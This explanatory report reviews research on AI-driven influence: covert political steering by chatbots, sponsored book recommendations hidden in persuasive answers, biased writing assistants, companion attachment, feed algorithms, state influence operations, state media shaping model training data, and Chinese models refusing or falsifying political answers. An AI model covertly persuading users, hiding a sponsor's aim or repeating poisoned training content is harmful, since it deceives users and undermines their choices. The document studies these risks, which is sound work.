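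The central estimate is probably too high for a real election. The assistant in the experiment always argued against the user's view, but a supplier that backed one side would direct much of its argument at people who already agreed with it. Velez and colleagues also expect smaller effects on issues where the parties are more divided.

A supplier could try to increase its influence by steering answers on more topics. In a sample of American conversations with Claude from September 2026, cited by Velez and colleagues, about 0.5% concerned elections or voting, but almost 6% touched on politics or social issues. A general tilt to the left or right could therefore affect over ten times as many conversations as a tilt on elections alone. But an audit would detect it more easily, because it would change answers on many subjects.

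Years of steering might shift opinions more than eight weeks did, but the weekly surveys showed no growing effect. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings for persuasion encountered over twice as many persuasive arguments as those with few openings, but were no more persuaded. However, even they averaged fewer than two conversations containing such arguments, too few to show much about the effect of hundreds. If each nudge fades within weeks, continuous steering would keep opinions slightly shifted without moving them further. Velez and colleagues planned a second survey a month later but dropped it because the first effect was so small.

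A company would gain the most influence by giving up caution and arguing openly for its side. Suppose that 8% of voters ask a chatbot about the election and that half of them use this company's. If each of these conversations had the full 21-point effect, the vote would shift by 0.84 points, over three times as much as from secretly steering a quarter of all voters. The real shift would surely be smaller, because the 21-point effect was measured on an unfamiliar issue, minutes after the conversation, and because people who ask about politics tend to have firmer opinions. Open persuasion would also attract publicity, but an owner who cares more about winning than about keeping customers might accept that.

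Finally, the researchers changed only the system prompt. They did not train a model to steer people more effectively, which a supplier could do.

### Advice about what to buy

Hidden aims work much better in shopping. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a real catalogue, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models. A random fifth of the books counted as sponsored.

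| How the sponsored books were promoted | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

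The detection score is the share of the books a person named as promoted that really were sponsored, averaged across everyone, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias. Labels made people better at spotting the promoted books but did not significantly reduce the number who chose one. The chatbot that pushed books openly beat the search page by 38.8 points, while the one that hid its promotion beat it by only 18.3.

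A chatbot that helps customers choose books has advantages over a political one. Every conversation is about the choice the supplier wants to influence, the customer has asked for advice, and the chatbot controls which options appear. The stakes in the study by Salvi and colleagues were also low, since about two-thirds of people took $1 when offered it in place of the book they had chosen. People would presumably be more careful when choosing a mortgage.

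*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which 233 people made imaginary decisions, each with one good option and three bad ones. In financial scenarios, people switched to a bad option in about 61% of cases after talking to an assistant with a hidden, harmful aim, compared with 28% after talking to a neutral one. (The paper's summary gives 62% and 36%.) In emotional scenarios, such as how to handle a conflict, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics did not increase the number of harmful choices, so a company would need little expertise to do damage.

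#### Advertising in ChatGPT

Advertising gives AI companies a commercial reason to influence their users' choices. OpenAI launched advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026. By October it had more than 100,000 advertisers in 83 countries, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that advertising revenue was running at $3 billion a year just after Cyber Monday on 30 November, up from $2 billion before the holiday season.

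ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to judge from the conversation what the user might want, and advertisers then compete in an auction, as Osmundson explains in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (2026). The system that chooses the ads runs separately from the one that writes the answers, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026).

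Keeping advertisements separate from answers matters more than any label. An advertisement beside an impartial answer resembles the second row of the table, where the chatbot did no better than a search page, within the margin of error. An answer that argues for the sponsor resembles the third row. OpenAI could earn more per advertisement by merging advertisements with answers, and may face pressure to do so. MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads Reaches $1B* (2026) notes that advertising agencies complained in August that they were not seeing results.

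### Help with writing

A supplier can also influence people who have not asked for advice or information. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that tended to suggest sentences favouring one side. Their posts and their answers to a survey afterwards leaned towards that side.

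Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues at Cornell Tech extended this to subjects such as the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), with 2,582 participants, opinions again moved towards the suggestions, by about half a point on a five-point scale according to Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds*. If that figure is right, biased suggestions moved people about as much as the open conversation about basic income did. Scientific American reports that most people noticed neither the bias nor the change in their views, and that warning them made no difference.

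Biased AI suggestions shifted people's opinions more than ready-made arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. The researchers think this is because people who accept a suggestion are in effect writing the argument themselves. That can't be the whole explanation, since people who did not accept the suggested text also shifted their opinions.

Like most research on persuasion, these experiments have the weakness that the researchers chose the subject. People writing emails at work rarely express a view on the death penalty, so a biased assistant would have few chances to sway them on it too. When it does have a chance, its influence is harder to notice than a chatbot's because it doesn't have to change the subject or start an argument.

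### Attachment

Someone who feels close to a chatbot may be slower to leave it. To study how such attachment develops, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks (*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, 2025). They adjusted the open-weight model's internal activity to vary how strongly it encouraged friendship with the user, on a scale from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (very warm and personal).

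After the first conversation, people rated the friendlier versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. But their sadness at the end of conversations, a sign of attachment, grew over the month, and it grew faster with the friendlier versions. People who had used the friendlier versions were also about 6 points more interested in future AI companionship.

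Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of all participants as showing signs of dependency, meaning that, in weekly ratings, they wanted the chatbot more while liking it less. "Dependency" is a strong word for this pattern. The friendlier versions caused about one extra case for every 23 people who used them, or one for every 11 when the conversations were also about personal matters. A month of friendly chat had no detectable effect on emotional health or loneliness.

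Attachment could also give suppliers more personal information. People felt comfortable telling the chatbot about themselves whatever its manner, and slightly more comfortable when it was friendly. In other research by the institute, 16,000 people played games in which they had reason to keep a secret from an AI partner. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen calls the systems' ability to get such secrets out of people superhuman.

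Companies can create attachment without meaning to. They usually train models on people's ratings of single conversations, which is when a warm manner is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at about 0.5 on their friendliness scale, and that the typical model released in 2025 scored about 0.3, after three years of models becoming friendlier. Attachment weakens one of the protections that Velez and colleagues count on, which is that users can leave over slanted answers, because people who would miss their assistant are less likely to give it up. It is still unknown whether attachment also makes people easier to persuade, because the four-week study by Kirk and colleagues did not try to change anyone's opinions about politics or products.

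## What does the record of search and social media companies show?

Search engines and social networks can change what their users do and, less reliably, what they think, but the effect on each person is usually tiny. Companies such as Google and Facebook were using machine learning to predict and steer behaviour long before chatbots became popular. Their record is the best evidence so far of what a company with a huge audience can do over many years.

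### How a feed decides what to show

A social network has far more posts available than anyone could read, so it has to choose. Platforms choose largely by predicting which posts will bring views, clicks and watch time, according to Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. When someone opens the app, a model estimates how likely that person is to like, share or comment on each post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen, then adds up the results. In a simple version with two responses,

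score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a comment × chance of a comment)

Suppose a like is worth 1 point and a comment 10. A holiday photo with a 20% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.30. A political rant with chances of 5% and 4% scores 0.45, so it appears higher in the feed. If the company cut the value of a comment to 1 point, the photo would score 0.21 and the rant 0.09, so the photo would appear higher. After showing the posts, the system records what the person does and uses it to improve the next prediction.

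Advertising works in much the same way, with money added. A shoe shop that bids $2 per click, on an advertisement with a 1% chance of a click, is worth 2 cents to the platform each time it appears. A charity that bids $1 with a 3% chance is worth 3 cents, so it can win the space with half the bid. (Real auctions also consider things like the quality of the advertisement.)

### Votes and moods

In an experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections, Facebook put a notice about voting at the top of 60 million people's feeds. The notice linked to polling places and showed pictures of up to six friends who had clicked an "I Voted" button. About 611,000 others got the notice without the pictures, and 613,000 got no notice (Bond, Fariss and colleagues, 2012, *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*).

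The researchers checked public voting records for 6.3 million users. The notice with friends' faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points, while the one without faces had no effect. Across 60 million people, that increase would be about 234,000 votes, but Bond and colleagues put the number at about 60,000 because they counted only the kind of user they could match to a voting record. They estimated that another 280,000 people voted because a close friend had seen the notice. That estimate is less certain because it depends on small differences between the friends of people in different groups.

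Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, found an effect of 0.24 points (95% confidence interval 0.03 to 0.44) after adjusting for whether people had voted in 2010. Without that adjustment, the effect was 0.17 points and could have been due to chance. They estimated a total of 270,000 extra votes, 90,000 of them direct.

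Both notices were non-partisan, but a company could show one only to supporters of the party it preferred. If a million of those supporters lived in one state, an effect of 0.24 percentage points would bring out 2,400 more voters. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Such targeting would be hard for outsiders to detect. *What would happen if twitter sent consequential messages* includes two screenshots of Google's home page from 27 October 2020, one with a reminder to vote and one without. Two screenshots aren't enough to tell whether Google chose who saw the reminder, and only Google has the records needed to find out.

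Facebook also tested whether a feed can change people's moods. For one week in January 2012, it hid some posts containing positive words from one group of users and some containing negative words from another. For comparison groups, it hid a similar number of posts at random. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) report that the test included 689,003 people, none of whom had been asked. People who saw fewer positive posts used one fewer positive word in every thousand words they wrote, and four more negative words in every ten thousand.

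Counting words is a crude way to measure moods, and people may have matched the tone of their friends without feeling any different. The experiment is at least as informative about who can run such tests as about moods. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, worried that Facebook had not properly obtained consent or let people opt out. But as a private company, Facebook did not have to follow the federal rules on human research.

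### The order of search results

*The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact on the outcomes of elections* (Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, 2015) reports five experiments in which 4,556 undecided voters in the US and India used a mock search engine to read about candidates. Everyone could open the same pages, but some people saw pages favouring one candidate at the top, while others saw pages favouring the rival there. Biased rankings could raise the number of people who preferred the favoured candidate by 20% or more, and many did not notice the bias.

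That figure is a proportional increase, so it sounds larger than it is. If 50 of 100 undecided voters prefer a candidate, a 20% increase raises the number to 60, a shift of 10 points. If a tenth of the electorate is undecided and all of them use the biased engine, the overall vote shifts by 1 point, which would still decide a close election.

The conditions favoured a large effect. Many of the American participants were judging candidates for prime minister of Australia, whom they knew little about, and the mock search engine was their only source. The effect was smaller among Indian voters during a real election. The experiments also don't show that any company has ranked results this way. Studies of Google's search engine have found little evidence that it limits people to views they already hold, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) note in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*.

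### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, on experiments that altered the platforms in five ways for consenting users.

| Change | Length | What users saw or did | Political attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first, instead of ranked posts | 3 months | Spent much less time on the platforms, saw more political and more untrustworthy content | No significant change |
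| A third less content from like-minded sources | 3 months | Saw less uncivil language | No measurable change |
| No reshared posts | 3 months | Saw less than half as much political news, knew less about the news | No significant change |
| No political advertisements | 6 weeks | No detectable change in turnout or donations | No detectable change |
| Account switched off | 6 weeks | Took less part in politics, mainly online | Little or no change |

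The first row comes from *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), and the second from *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023). Scimex, a science news service, summarises the experiment on reshared posts. For *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* (2026), Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues removed advertisements from the feeds of some of the 36,906 Facebook users and 25,925 Instagram users they studied.

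These results are strong evidence against the idea that feeds control what people believe, but weaker evidence against small effects. Nyhan and colleagues, with 23,377 participants, could rule out only changes of 0.12 standard deviations or more. The covert steering of chatbot users described in the last section had an effect of 0.034, which an experiment with that precision would most likely have missed.

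Advertising may be worth buying even when an experiment finds "no detectable effect". A brief from the Cato Institute reports an experiment in which another $1,000 of Facebook advertising brought at most 8.7 votes from people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Earlier research estimated that television advertising brought 6 votes for the same money. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether Facebook advertisements were worthless or slightly better value than television.

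In the account experiment, leaving Facebook may have reduced support for Donald Trump, though the effect missed the threshold the researchers had set in advance (Allcott, Gentzkow, Mason and colleagues, 2024, *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*). Gentzkow said in a news release, quoted in PsyPost's *Did access to Facebook help Trump in the 2020 election*, that the effect, if real, was big enough to affect a close election.

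Meta could not block any of the results, and Nyhan and colleagues say that the academics made the final decisions about the analysis. Still, the experiments covered only one election, on platforms that show little political content. Political posts made up 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw.

### X's feed

Experiments on X, formerly Twitter, found effects on attitudes where the Meta studies did not. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues describe an experiment that did not need the company's help. Their browser extension intercepted the feed, used a language model to find posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved those posts up or down before the user saw them.

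The experiment lasted ten days in the summer of 2024 and had 1,256 participants. On a scale from 0 to 100, people who saw less of this hostile content became 2.1 points warmer towards the other party, and people who saw more of it became 2.5 points colder. Three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X. The changes to the feed had no clear effect on how much people used X, so a company could probably show more or less of this content without losing much business.

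In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X to spend seven weeks on either X's own algorithmic feed or a chronological one. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. An overall index of their political opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party did not change.

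Switching the algorithm off had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the algorithm had changed whom people followed. Of those who switched it on, 11.7% followed a conservative account afterwards, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switch it off still see posts from the accounts they found through it. If this explanation is right, the Meta studies may have found nothing because they removed the algorithm from people it had already influenced for years. People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from everyone else in ways the survey missed, which would produce the same asymmetry.

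An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing posts in 2016, years before Elon Musk bought the company, so the conservative shift on X does not necessarily reflect his will. An algorithm designed to increase engagement can develop a political lean without anyone intending it. X's algorithm also cut the share of posts from news organisations from 27% to 11% and raised the share from political activists from 22% to 27%.

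Stray and colleagues tried to use ranking for good. Their browser extension gave users of Facebook, Reddit and X one of five alternative rankings, most of which promoted posts likely to appeal to both political sides or challenge stereotypes. The study followed 9,386 people for up to six months. Taken together, the rankings reduced hostility between the parties by 0.03 standard deviations. Seven of the ten outcomes chosen in advance did not change, including knowledge of the news and support for political violence. The effect might have been larger if the extension had worked on phones.

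### Cambridge Analytica

The British consultancy Cambridge Analytica, which worked for Trump's 2016 campaign, became the best-known case of supposed mass manipulation through social media. Its chief executive boasted that it could predict the personality of every adult in the United States and tailor advertisements to it. Its data came from a Facebook personality quiz that collected information about the people who took it and their friends. Summerfield and colleagues say 50 million people were affected, the figure in early news reports, but Facebook later put the number at up to 87 million.

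Some research made the boast sound plausible. *Data-Driven Computational Social Network Science* describes how researchers inferred people's personalities from their Facebook "Likes" and used those inferences to influence purchases. In the best-known study, published in 2017, Sandra Matz and colleagues reported up to 50% more purchases when advertisements matched people's personalities. Dean Eckles and colleagues objected that Facebook's own system had decided who within each audience saw which advertisement, so the people who saw matching advertisements may have been more likely to buy anyway.

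Cambridge Analytica was a much more ordinary business than it had advertised, according to the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, which searched its premises in 2018. The office reported to Parliament in 2020 that the company mostly used standard methods and had probably exaggerated when it claimed to have more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million Americans. Some of its staff privately doubted that its predictions were accurate. The office also concluded that the company had played no part in the Brexit referendum beyond some early enquiries, although Summerfield and colleagues repeat the common belief that it targeted advertisements during the campaign.

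Cambridge Analytica misused personal data, and regulators punished Facebook for allowing it. The investigators did not measure whether the advertisements changed any votes. A large effect is unlikely, since tailored messages rarely beat the best single message and removing all political advertisements in 2020 made no detectable difference. Cambridge Analytica also lacked Facebook's main advantage, the ability to change what people saw, watch what they did next and try again.

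### When the platform knows what only looks good

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), by the economists Daron Acemoglu, Ali Makhdoumi, Azarakhsh Malekian and Asuman Ozdaglar, considers a platform that knows more about its products' appeal than its users do. Some products are "glossy": they look better than they are, and users discover their faults only when the gloss wears off. A platform with data on many earlier users can learn which products are glossy. The economists show that this knowledge helps users if the gloss wears off quickly and harms them if it lasts.

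A simple example shows why. A platform recommends either a plain budgeting app or a glossy one, and earns £1 for every week that the user keeps it. The plain app has a 60% chance of suiting the user, who then keeps it all year and gains £1 a week. Otherwise the user loses £1 in the first week and gives up. The platform can expect to earn 0.6 × 52 + 0.4 × 1 = £31.60, and the user can expect to gain 0.6 × 52 − 0.4 × 1 = £30.80. The glossy app costs the user £1 a week, and the user keeps it until its appeal fades.

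| How long the gloss lasts | User's expected result if the platform can't tell the apps apart | User's expected result if it can |
|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | gains £13.40 | gains £30.80 |
| 40 weeks | loses £4.60 | loses £40.00 |

A platform that can't tell the apps apart recommends each half the time. Once it can, it recommends whichever earns it more. The plain app earns it £31.60. The glossy app earns it £4 if the gloss lasts 4 weeks and £40 if it lasts 40, so the platform recommends the plain app in the first case and the glossy app in the second. The user gets opposite results in the two cases, although the platform's knowledge and profit motive are the same.

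In the economists' full model, a wider choice of products lets the platform manipulate users more, because it can offer more bad products that look appealing at first. The model is theoretical and doesn't show how long this false appeal lasts in real markets. Users soon notice that a video is tedious, but someone who buys a poor pension may take decades to find out. The false appeal of a political claim probably also lasts a long time, since voters seldom learn whether an argument that convinced them was true.

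### Small effects that outsiders can't see

An effect of a fraction of a percentage point would be of little use to a local campaign, but it could be valuable to a company with hundreds of millions of users. Facebook had 231 million monthly users in the US in late 2020. The same small effect is also very hard for anyone else to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of d between two groups, a researcher needs roughly this many people in each:

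n = 16 × p × (1 − p) / d²

Here p is the share of people who would act anyway. For the voting notice, with turnout of about 50% and an effect of 0.39 points, n is about 260,000 in each group, so an independent study would need over half a million people with known voting records. Stray and colleagues had a large team and six months, and ended up with 9,386 participants.

This gives platforms an advantage over campaigners. The public can barely establish that a company made a small change, but the company can find out whether it worked. Piccardi and colleagues write that platforms hold "the sole power" to study how feeds affect people, and they built their extension partly to get around that. Even with the extension, a platform can change its algorithm during a study without telling anyone, as Gauthier and colleagues point out.

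But uncertainty about small effects is not evidence that large ones exist. The Meta studies would have detected a powerful influence on attitudes if removing the ranking had been enough to undo it. The evidence suggests that platforms can tip close contests, especially through turnout, but are much less able to change the outcome of lopsided ones.

### How chatbots may differ

A feed can only choose among things other people have written, whereas a chatbot can write an argument and answer objections to it. The feed experiments may therefore underestimate how much a chatbot's supplier could influence people by arguing openly.

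In other respects, chatbots are at a disadvantage. The voting notice worked only when it showed friends' faces, and a chatbot has no friends to show. X's algorithm had a lasting influence because it changed which accounts people followed, and those accounts kept supplying political posts afterwards. A chatbot that remembers past conversations might have a similar lasting influence, but nobody has shown that it does.

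Chatbots also resemble Facebook more than X in how much politics their users encounter. About half the posts in the X feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected were political, compared with the 6.9% on Facebook. Roughly 6% of conversations with Claude touch on politics or social issues. The definitions differ, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that X is a poor model for the typical chatbot. Shopping may be a better place to look for similar effects, because a company whose chatbot recommends products has the same incentives as the platform with the two apps.

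## How are governments using AI to shape what people believe and do?

Governments have changed what some chatbots say, but nobody has shown that this changes what many of the chatbots' users believe. Covert online campaigns that use AI have mostly failed to attract an audience. Governments have probably had more effect on behaviour by using AI to watch and threaten people, which doesn't require persuading them.

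Few governments own a product that millions of people consult every day, as Google and OpenAI do. The rest have to work through other people's platforms or put pressure on the companies that run them.

### Fake accounts and fake institutes

Much of what outsiders know about state influence operations comes from threat reports, in which AI suppliers describe accounts they have banned. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT users, very likely in Russia, who promoted the "International Burke Institute". The institute claimed to be an Israel-based community of experts that included Francis Fukuyama and Noam Chomsky, and it published a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 came from elsewhere on the internet. One article, on migration, was attributed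 to an Australian professor of food science.

The operators made minor use of ChatGPT, to write promotional posts and comments, and mostly copied the content for their website. Few people saw the typical post, though the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two Chinese operations that found even less of an audience. One blamed data centres for Americans' rising electricity bills, and the other attacked US tariffs and technology policy. The people behind the first probably worked for a private company with provincial governments as clients. They had ChatGPT edit their work reports, which discussed how to build believable Facebook accounts and keep spare ones in case of a ban. OpenAI has a stake in this subject because it needs data centres itself, but it acknowledges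 that the operators were joining a real American debate. It found no sign that they had shifted opinion.

In 2025 Anthropic described a commercial operation that used Claude to run more than 100 fake accounts for its clients and to decide when each should comment on or share a post. None of the operation's content went viral. Google reported the same year that state-linked operators were using Gemini to work faster, but had not developed new abilities with it.

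#### The Breakout Scale

OpenAI rates influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo, a specialist in the field, proposed in 2020 before joining the company. Its six categories are based on how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it.

| Category | How far the operation spreads | Operations with this rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, no spread to real audiences | The Chinese campaign on tariffs and technology (2026) |
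| 2 | One platform with some spread, or several without | The highest rating among the five operations in OpenAI's first report (2024) |
| 3 | Several platforms, with spread to real audiences | The Burke Institute (2026), at the lower end |
| 4 | Mainstream media pick it up | |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat it | |
| 6 | It leads to a political response, or calls for violence | |

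The ratings for the first report come from Tadepalli. Tadepalli also says that many of those operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The scale measures how widely content spreads, not whether it persuades people. People can share a story without changing their minds, and a hundred long private conversations would stay in Category 1 even if they changed the mind of everyone involved. AI systems beat human experts at persuasion by making many factual claims in a conversation, but the operators in these reports mostly asked for short comments. Their failure is therefore weak evidence of what a state could achieve if it got people to talk to a persuasive chatbot.

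Threat reports also cover only the operations that suppliers catch. OpenAI says that China's strategy emphasises open-weight models run on local computers, where suppliers can't monitor their use. In January 2026 Olejnik knew of no state agency or platform that systematically identified large operations relying heavily on AI. The reports probably miss many operations, but the missing ones are more likely to be small, because an operation that reached millions of people would be hard to hide.

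#### GoLaxy

Leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Beijing company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, give the most detailed look inside such a business. The New York Times reported on them in August 2025, and Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson later published them in *The GoLaxy Documents* through Vanderbilt University. According to an essay in The Salt Lake Tribune (2025), GoLaxy had profiled at least 117 members of the US Congress, more than 2,000 other American public figures, and over 5,000 accounts belonging to people in Taiwan.

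GoLaxy denied the claims, and Axios could not verify the documents before their release (*Foreign disinformation enters AI-powered era*, 2025). Even if the documents are genuine, profiling people is only preparation for influencing them. According to the essay, GoLaxy's active operations seemed confined to the Indo-Pacific region.

*Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that GoLaxy's fake accounts achieved much. The accounts in the files were at an early stage, and fully autonomous systems seemed to be mostly still in testing. GoLaxy struggled to create fake people on Facebook and was short of money. To avoid detection, each persona posted from a single device with a stable internet address and a fixed time zone. This makes adding accounts slower and more expensive, however cheaply a model writes their posts.

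Ohlberg sees GoLaxy as one of many Chinese firms that monitor and steer public opinion for profit. In 2016 a central directive required government bodies at every level to respond quickly to surges of public anger online. Courts, hospitals and tax offices began buying software to track what people said about them, and some firms added tools for posting comments in bulk.

Generative AI may help these firms more abroad than in China, where labour is not scarce. The Communist Youth League alone can call on 20 million part-time volunteers to post comments. But few of the available workers write convincing English or Japanese, which language models can produce. Even so, Chinese authorities generally can't delete opposing posts on foreign platforms, as they can at home.

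### Changing what models learn

A government can influence a chatbot it doesn't control by changing the text the model learns from. State media are well placed to do this because they publish huge amounts of consistently worded text for free, while many independent publishers charge readers.

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, traced this process for China. They first searched CulturaX, a public collection of training text, for long passages shared with news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.6% of the total. That is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share with matches reached 24%. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government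 or news sites, so a supplier that blocked those sites would miss most of the material.

Companies keep their training data secret, so the researchers tested commercial models for signs that they had been trained on state media. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed 3% to 10% of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for common phrases from the Chinese web. This suggests that the training data included the state media phrases.

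To find out whether such text changes a model's answers, Waight and colleagues trained Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, further. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on only 6,400 scripted news articles answered questions in Chinese about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did. Asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles called China a democratic country. Other Chinese text also made answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect.

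Commercial models behave as one would expect from this. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same political questions in Chinese and English, translated the answers into one language, and had nine people judge them without knowing the original language of each. For questions about China, the judges found the answer to the Chinese-language version more favourable to the government 75% of the time. For other subjects, the figure was about 50%, the rate expected by chance.

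The researchers also compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. Models tended to describe governments more favourably when answering in the language of a country with little press freedom. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the main tests on 2026 models and found the same pattern, along with much higher rates of memorised phrases.

The training experiment is good evidence that state media can change a model, though a small model with extra training only roughly approximates a commercial one. The comparison between countries is weaker evidence because people in unfree countries may write differently about their governments for other reasons, including fear. Waight and colleagues think the influence so far has been indirect and unintentional, but they worry that governments will now pursue it deliberately.

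None of these tests measured what readers came to believe. China has blocked ChatGPT since 2023, so most people who receive its answers in Chinese are presumably abroad or using software to get around the block. The effect may matter more in smaller countries that allow foreign chatbots and whose language appears mainly in state-controlled media.

#### Websites written for chatbots

Russia may already be trying to influence chatbots. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, warned that the network seemed designed to influence chatbots rather than human readers.

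Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 the monitoring company NewsGuard reported that leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of answers to relevant questions. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots 13 questions about Kremlin-linked claims, using them from Manchester and Bern. Only 5% of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8% referred to Kremlin-linked sites (University of Technology Sydney, 2025).

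Alyukov and colleagues think chatbots cite these sites when they can find little else on a subject. An article from Riddle argues this is compatible with NewsGuard's result, because propaganda does best on obscure subjects that reliable sources have not covered. If so, the percentage depends largely on which questions the researchers choose. Neither figure is the share of false answers an ordinary user would see, since few people ask about obscure Russian rumours. The second test was also small, so it can't rule out a larger effect on other subjects.

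A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false story the day it appears, but its supplier can stop this by blocking the site that published it. False stories the model learned in training are harder to remove without making the model worse.

#### What Chinese models leave out

Chinese models also influence what users learn by refusing to answer. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No model from outside China refused more than 3% of the time.

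Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist who contributed to nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the foreign models.

Censored training data can't easily explain the whole difference in refusal rates between Chinese and foreign models. If it did, Chinese models should refuse much less often in English, but refusal rates differed far less between languages than between Chinese and foreign models. The gap between the models was also much smaller on less sensitive subjects. Pan and Xu still caution that they compared existing models and did not establish that regulation caused the refusals.

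Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, examined why Chinese models refuse requests by changing one detail of a request at a time. The models were much more likely to refuse the same request when it concerned China instead of a foreign or imaginary country. Whether a request involved organising people mattered more than whether it criticised the government, and the models often refused to help with peaceful rallies supporting the government. Chinese social media censors have similarly prioritised stopping collective action over silencing complaints.

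These refusals could keep people from acting together without changing their opinions. Open-weight models refuse too, so people who download them outside China may also get some of China's political limits. But a model's strictness did not predict how hard its refusals were to get around, and nobody has measured whether the refusals stop real protests.

### Surveillance joined to prediction

Coercion changes what people do by threatening them. Like persuasion, it gives power in Dahl's sense, but it doesn't have to change what anyone believes or wants.

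Governments have used surveillance software for years to pick out people for investigation. Human Rights Watch has documented a police system in Xinjiang, a region of western China, that did this by combining data from checkpoints, cameras and phones. It treated some legal behaviour, such as using a lot of electricity, as suspicious. Police sent some of the people it flagged to detention camps. The detentions are well documented, but there is no good evidence that the system could predict who would break the law.

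Requests to ChatGPT show that Chinese officials want more such systems. OpenAI reports that government entities asked for help with a proposal for an "early warning" system to track the travel of people classed as Uyghur-related and high-risk. (The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people in Xinjiang.) Another user, who seemed to have links to the police, wanted a system that would collect "harmful" posts by "key persons" and alert officials. ChatGPT gave general advice on storing data but not on collecting it. These requests do not show that anyone built either system or that it worked.

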